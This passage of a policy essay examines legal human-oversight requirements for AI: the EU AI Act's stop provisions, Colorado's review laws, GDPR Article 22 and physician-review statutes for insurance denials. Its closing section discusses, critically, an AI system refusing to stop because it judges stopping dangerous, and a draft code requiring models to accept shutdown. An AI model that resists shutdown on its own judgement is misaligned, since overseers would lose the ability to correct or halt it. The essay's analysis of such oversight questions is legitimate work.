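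One problem was that the technical standards were late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the law. In practice, a standard could therefore settle what "appropriate" oversight and a "safe state" mean for many systems. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been preparing one on logging, transparency and human oversight. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

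The delay gives the standards bodies a chance to require evidence that oversight works. They could ask providers to run planted-error tests and report the results, or accept a checklist that providers can complete without testing anyone. This choice may affect people more than the difference between Parliament's wording and the final text.

The Omnibus also changed two provisions that affect oversight indirectly. The original act required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. The Omnibus weakened this to a duty to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. It also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk and so whether Article 14 applies to it.

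### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 AI law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205*, did not require human review when it might harm the person it was meant to protect. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, calls the law the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It covered AI that made, or was a substantial factor in, "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. A company that decided against a consumer had to explain why, let her correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review "if technically feasible". But the company did not have to offer an appeal that was "not in the best interest of the consumer", for instance because delay might endanger her life or safety.

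There is good reason to skip a review that would delay urgent help. If software sends a patient to the nearest hospital when she has asked for another one, an appeal that kept the ambulance waiting could kill her. But most appeals cause no delay, because the original decision stays in force while somebody reconsiders it. A company could usually avoid the danger by acting first and hearing the appeal afterwards, so it would not need to refuse one.

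The bill did not say who would judge the consumer's best interest, so the company that had just decided against her would have judged it first. Companies that relied on the general exemptions in section 1705, such as the one for immediate steps to protect someone's life, had to prove they qualified. The best-interest clause was in section 1703, so this burden did not clearly apply to it. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law. A better clause would have let the consumer decide for herself unless she was unable to.

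On 14 May 2026 Colorado's governor signed a replacement. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a consumer who receives an adverse decision that software materially influenced can ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and must:

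- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training in how to conduct the review;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

This definition is much more precise than the calls for "meaningful" human input that Green criticised. A doctor who signed denials in batches without opening the files would clearly fail it. A reviewer who reads every file and upholds nearly every decision is harder to judge, because she may be defaulting to the output or the software may usually be right. The definition covers how the reviewer works but sets no standard for how many errors she must catch.

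The new condition in the 2026 law can excuse a company when a review would cost too much, whereas the 2024 law excused one when an appeal would be bad for the consumer. Suppose a proper review costs $40 and one review in 20 overturns a refusal, so that each corrected refusal costs $800. That is little compared with what an applicant loses when wrongly refused a mortgage. But a company that lends $500 at a time would lose money on such reviews and could call them commercially unreasonable, even though its customers may badly need the loans.

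The attorney general must adopt rules on the review right by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin. The Colorado Attorney General's Office says it filed a draft on 11 August 2026. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October. According to the department's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026), Rule 7 of the draft explains when review is meaningful and lists factors for judging whether it is commercially reasonable.

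MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that the draft shifts the presumption in favour of review when a company denies someone a basic need and the harm is severe and irreversible. This would partly fix the cost condition, because lenders and landlords could less easily skip review to save money in the cases that matter most. The draft would also require reviewers to be independent where feasible and forbid them to use automated tools, which should stop a company from having a second program check the first while a person signs the result.

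Enforcement may be the weakest part of the new law. Consumers cannot sue under it. If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, he must give it 60 days to do so before taking action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This arrangement ends in 2030. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law for the budget year ending June 2027, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. From 2028, the attorney general must report each year on enforcement actions and on the time he gave companies to fix violations, but he does not have to report how many consumers asked for a review or how many decisions changed as a result.

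The law also leaves out some of the decisions that made human review controversial. It treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's separate insurance law on algorithms, and most of it doesn't apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. A patient whose health insurer denied her claims in bulk would therefore probably have to rely on other laws.

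### Human involvement as a way out of regulation

Article 14 and Colorado's laws treat human review as a company's duty. Other laws regulate automated decisions only when no human takes part, so a company can avoid some duties by involving a person.

The best-known example is Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not apply if a human was genuinely involved in the decision from the start.

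That gives companies a reason to buy the cheapest human involvement that will satisfy the law. Suppose a lender makes a million decisions a year, and the duties that come with automated decisions cost it €3 per decision. Paying someone to click "approve" costs €0.10 per decision. The lender saves €2.9 million a year by adding the click, unless it expects to pay more than that in penalties. Regulators' guidelines forbid fabricated human involvement, but a regulator has to find out what the reviewer actually does before it can act.

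The EU's highest court closed part of this gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a score, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could have avoided Article 22 because it didn't make the final decision, and the lender could have avoided it by having an employee sign.

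California's privacy regulator exempts automated systems from its rules on significant decisions if a human is sufficiently involved. From 1 January 2027, companies that use automated technology for these decisions must give notice beforehand, explain on request how they used it and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses that output with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Earlier drafts also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, but the regulator dropped that provision.

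The definition would exclude a reviewer who only clicks to approve the software's output. But a company that complies fully owes the applicant none of these disclosures, even though the software may have strongly influenced the reviewer. Most of the judges in the bail study did worse than the tool when they overruled it, despite having real authority and extra information. Human involvement is therefore not a good enough reason to stop telling people about the software or testing it.

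The UK reduced the incentive in a different way. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 and lets companies make significant automated decisions in many more circumstances, though it keeps tight limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. Companies must still tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that phrase covers. A British lender now has less reason to pretend that a person decides, because it can usually automate the decision openly, but it can still avoid the safeguards by claiming that its reviewers are meaningfully involved.

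Colorado's new law instead applies when the software's output is more than a minor factor in a decision and affects the outcome, even if a person makes that decision. Businesses have asked the state to give human involvement more weight. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms and banks, wants the attorney general to define "materially influence" using a standard based on human involvement. It argues that software that selects accounts or applications for a person to review should not count as influencing that person's decision.

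SIFMA's request is reasonable for sorting that only sends doubtful cases to a person who reviews them from scratch. Heavily regulating this kind of sorting could discourage companies from using human reviewers at all. But sorting can also determine who comes under suspicion. If software selects 1,000 of 100,000 applicants for extra checks and a person rejects 200 of them, that person made every rejection but could only reject applicants the software had selected. If the software selects mostly immigrants, even a fair reviewer will reject mostly immigrants.

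Colorado's older privacy rules show how a law can avoid rewarding companies for nominal human review. The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* distinguish processing that is solely automated, human-reviewed and human-involved. If profiling creates a foreseeable risk of certain harms, such as unfair treatment, a company must assess the profiling, including the software, in all three cases, though adding a person may change its other duties.

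### Denials that a physician must review

Several American states have gone further for health insurance and require a clinician to make the decision. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, forbids AI to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do that. A 2025 Texas law forbids insurers' reviewers to use an automated system to make an adverse determination, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, using independent medical judgement and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

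These laws require human review only for denials, so software can still approve care immediately. This makes the review safer for patients, because if a physician wrongly overturns the software's refusal, the insurer pays for care it didn't owe, but the patient isn't denied treatment. The review can still harm patients by delaying decisions, and it protects them only if the physician looks at their cases.

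A physician's signature makes a denial lawful, or at least look lawful, so insurers have a reason to collect signatures quickly. Many states already required a doctor's review when Cigna was denying claims in bulk. Arizona's wording is better than a bare signature requirement because it bars the physician from relying on a recommendation alone. But a regulator cannot tell from a signed denial whether the physician exercised independent judgement. To check, the regulator would need records of how long she spent and which files she opened, or an independent review of a random sample of her denials.

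### What excuses the human and who decides

These conditions differ most in who gets to decide that less human involvement is acceptable:

| Condition | What reduces or removes the human's role | Who decides first | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from intervening (Parliament's Amendment 319, rejected) | A stop would increase risk or harm performance | Probably the provider | National authority |
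| Proportionality (AI Act, Article 14) | The system's risks, autonomy and context | Provider | National authority |
| Exemption by law (two-person biometric check) | EU or national law considers the check disproportionate | Legislature | Courts |
| The person's own interest (Colorado, 2024) | An appeal would be bad for the consumer | Company | Attorney general |
| Cost (Colorado, 2026) | Review is not commercially reasonable | Company | Attorney general |
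| Human already involved (GDPR, UK and California) | A person took a real part in the decision | Company | Privacy regulator, and in Europe the courts |

In most rows, the organisation that would save money by removing the human is also the first to decide whether it is allowed to. This is often unavoidable because nobody else knows the system as well, but it makes the last column important. An outside body can check a condition more easily if it depends on something measurable. The cost of a review is fairly easy to document, but it is much harder to establish afterwards what was in a consumer's best interest or whether a person was really involved.

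### A power-grid protection system

A short circuit on a high-voltage line can start a fire, destroy equipment or lead to a blackout. Protection systems detect it and open circuit breakers, often within about a tenth of a second. Most use fixed rules, but suppose a grid company installs one that uses machine learning.

The AI Act treats safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk. Under the amended definition, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. The protection system has that purpose, so Article 14 would apply. Software that only makes the grid more efficient would generally not count unless its failure could endanger people or property.

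Nobody could take just a tenth of a second to approve each opening of a breaker, and Article 14 doesn't require it. Under the proportionality condition, engineers could set the system's limits, test it on simulated faults and review what it did after each event. The stop is harder to design. A button that switched the protection off would have satisfied the Commission's original clause, but it would have left the line live and unprotected.

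Parliament's exception would have given the provider a strong argument for having no stop, since interrupting the protection can increase the risk. But if a software fault made the system start disconnecting healthy lines, the engineers would need to stop it urgently. The final wording is better for both situations because it directs the provider towards a stop with a safe result, such as handing the line over to a conventional backup system. Disconnecting the line would be safe only if the rest of the grid could carry the load.

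The provider would make most of these judgements itself. For this category of system, it can assess its own compliance before selling the product, without review by an independent body. A national authority can demand the documents and order changes, but it might not do so until something had gone wrong. The GDPR and Colorado's laws would not help, because the system makes no decision about an individual person.

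### A refused loan

When software refuses someone a loan, the need for speed doesn't justify leaving out human review, because a person could reconsider the refusal the next day. The AI Act classes most software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so once Article 14 applies, bank staff will have to be able to disregard its output. But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to review a particular application. An applicant who wants a review has to know about her rights under the GDPR and consumer credit law and rely on those.

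Colorado's 2024 law would have given a rejected loan applicant an appeal to a human, because a person can feasibly review a loan decision and the review is unlikely to endanger the applicant. It exempted banks that federal or state regulators already examined under equivalent rules. The 2026 law gives the applicant a human review only if it is commercially reasonable, so the chance of getting one may depend on the size of the loan.

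Her lender may also argue that the software did not make the decision. Under one possible standard in the draft rules, an output can count as minor if independent factors mattered much more, and companies can show this by pointing to a human's independent analysis. AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, objects that high-volume lenders often decide by fixed policy instead, such as refusing anyone with a recent bankruptcy or a credit score below a minimum. It wants the rules to recognise such policies as independent factors.

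The argument works for the bankruptcy rule. A model's score did not cause the refusal, and having a person review every case would not make the rule any more independent of the model. The argument is much weaker for a minimum credit score, because that rule turns a software-generated score into a refusal. In the SCHUFA case, the European court treated that kind of reliance on a score as a reason to regulate the score.

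Human review could help her in either case, but the reviewer would need different powers in each. A reviewer who can check the records may discover that the bankruptcy belongs to another person with the same name. If the bankruptcy is hers but followed an illness from which she has recovered, the reviewer can help only if the lender allows exceptions to its policy. Colorado's definition of meaningful review requires authority to override the decision, so a lender that allowed no exceptions would have trouble meeting it.

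The lender first decides whether a human review is reasonable and whether its software influenced the result. The attorney general can check those decisions, but one applicant's complaint may not reveal a pattern. The attorney general would learn more by asking lenders how many reviews they refused as too expensive, how large those loans were, and how often completed reviews changed the outcome.

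### The argument for an unconditional stop

Some people will object that nobody should be able to weaken the power to stop an AI system, whatever conditions apply to review. Microsoft took a similar position in September 2026 when it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. THE Journal reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it to guide development from 2027. The code is a voluntary commitment, so Microsoft could weaken it in a later version.

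The main argument for such a rule is that any exception depends on the judgement of whoever applies it. If an AI system may refuse to stop when it judges stopping to be dangerous, the refusal relies on a judgement that may have failed. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco had misclassified the collision. If a bystander had been able to press a stop button, the car should have stopped without weighing that request against its own mistaken assessment.

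Providers are also poor judges of when they should be exempt. They have to decide in advance when stopping the system would do harm, and Boeing's assumptions about pilots show how wrong a manufacturer can be about an emergency it hasn't tested. A provider could save money by leaving out a stop function that is difficult to build, and an unconditional rule gives it a reason to solve the engineering problem instead.

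Much of the evidence against human review does not apply to a stop button. A reviewer who must approve every output has many chances to overrule correct ones, while a stop button changes nothing until somebody uses it. But a single mistaken or malicious stop can do great damage, for example if a panicking operator or an intruder shuts down a hospital's power supply. Some systems, such as an aircraft's flight controls, have no safe off state.

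These dangers are better reasons to regulate who may press the stop button and when, and to design carefully what happens next, than to leave the button out. Aviation already separates the power to intervene from the rules for using it. Pilots must follow TCAS commands, for example, but they still have the controls. Parliament's amendment put its exception in the design requirement, where it could have removed the stop button altogether. The same warning would have done less harm in the operating instructions, because a grid engineer who read it would hesitate to interrupt a working protection system but could still stop a faulty one.
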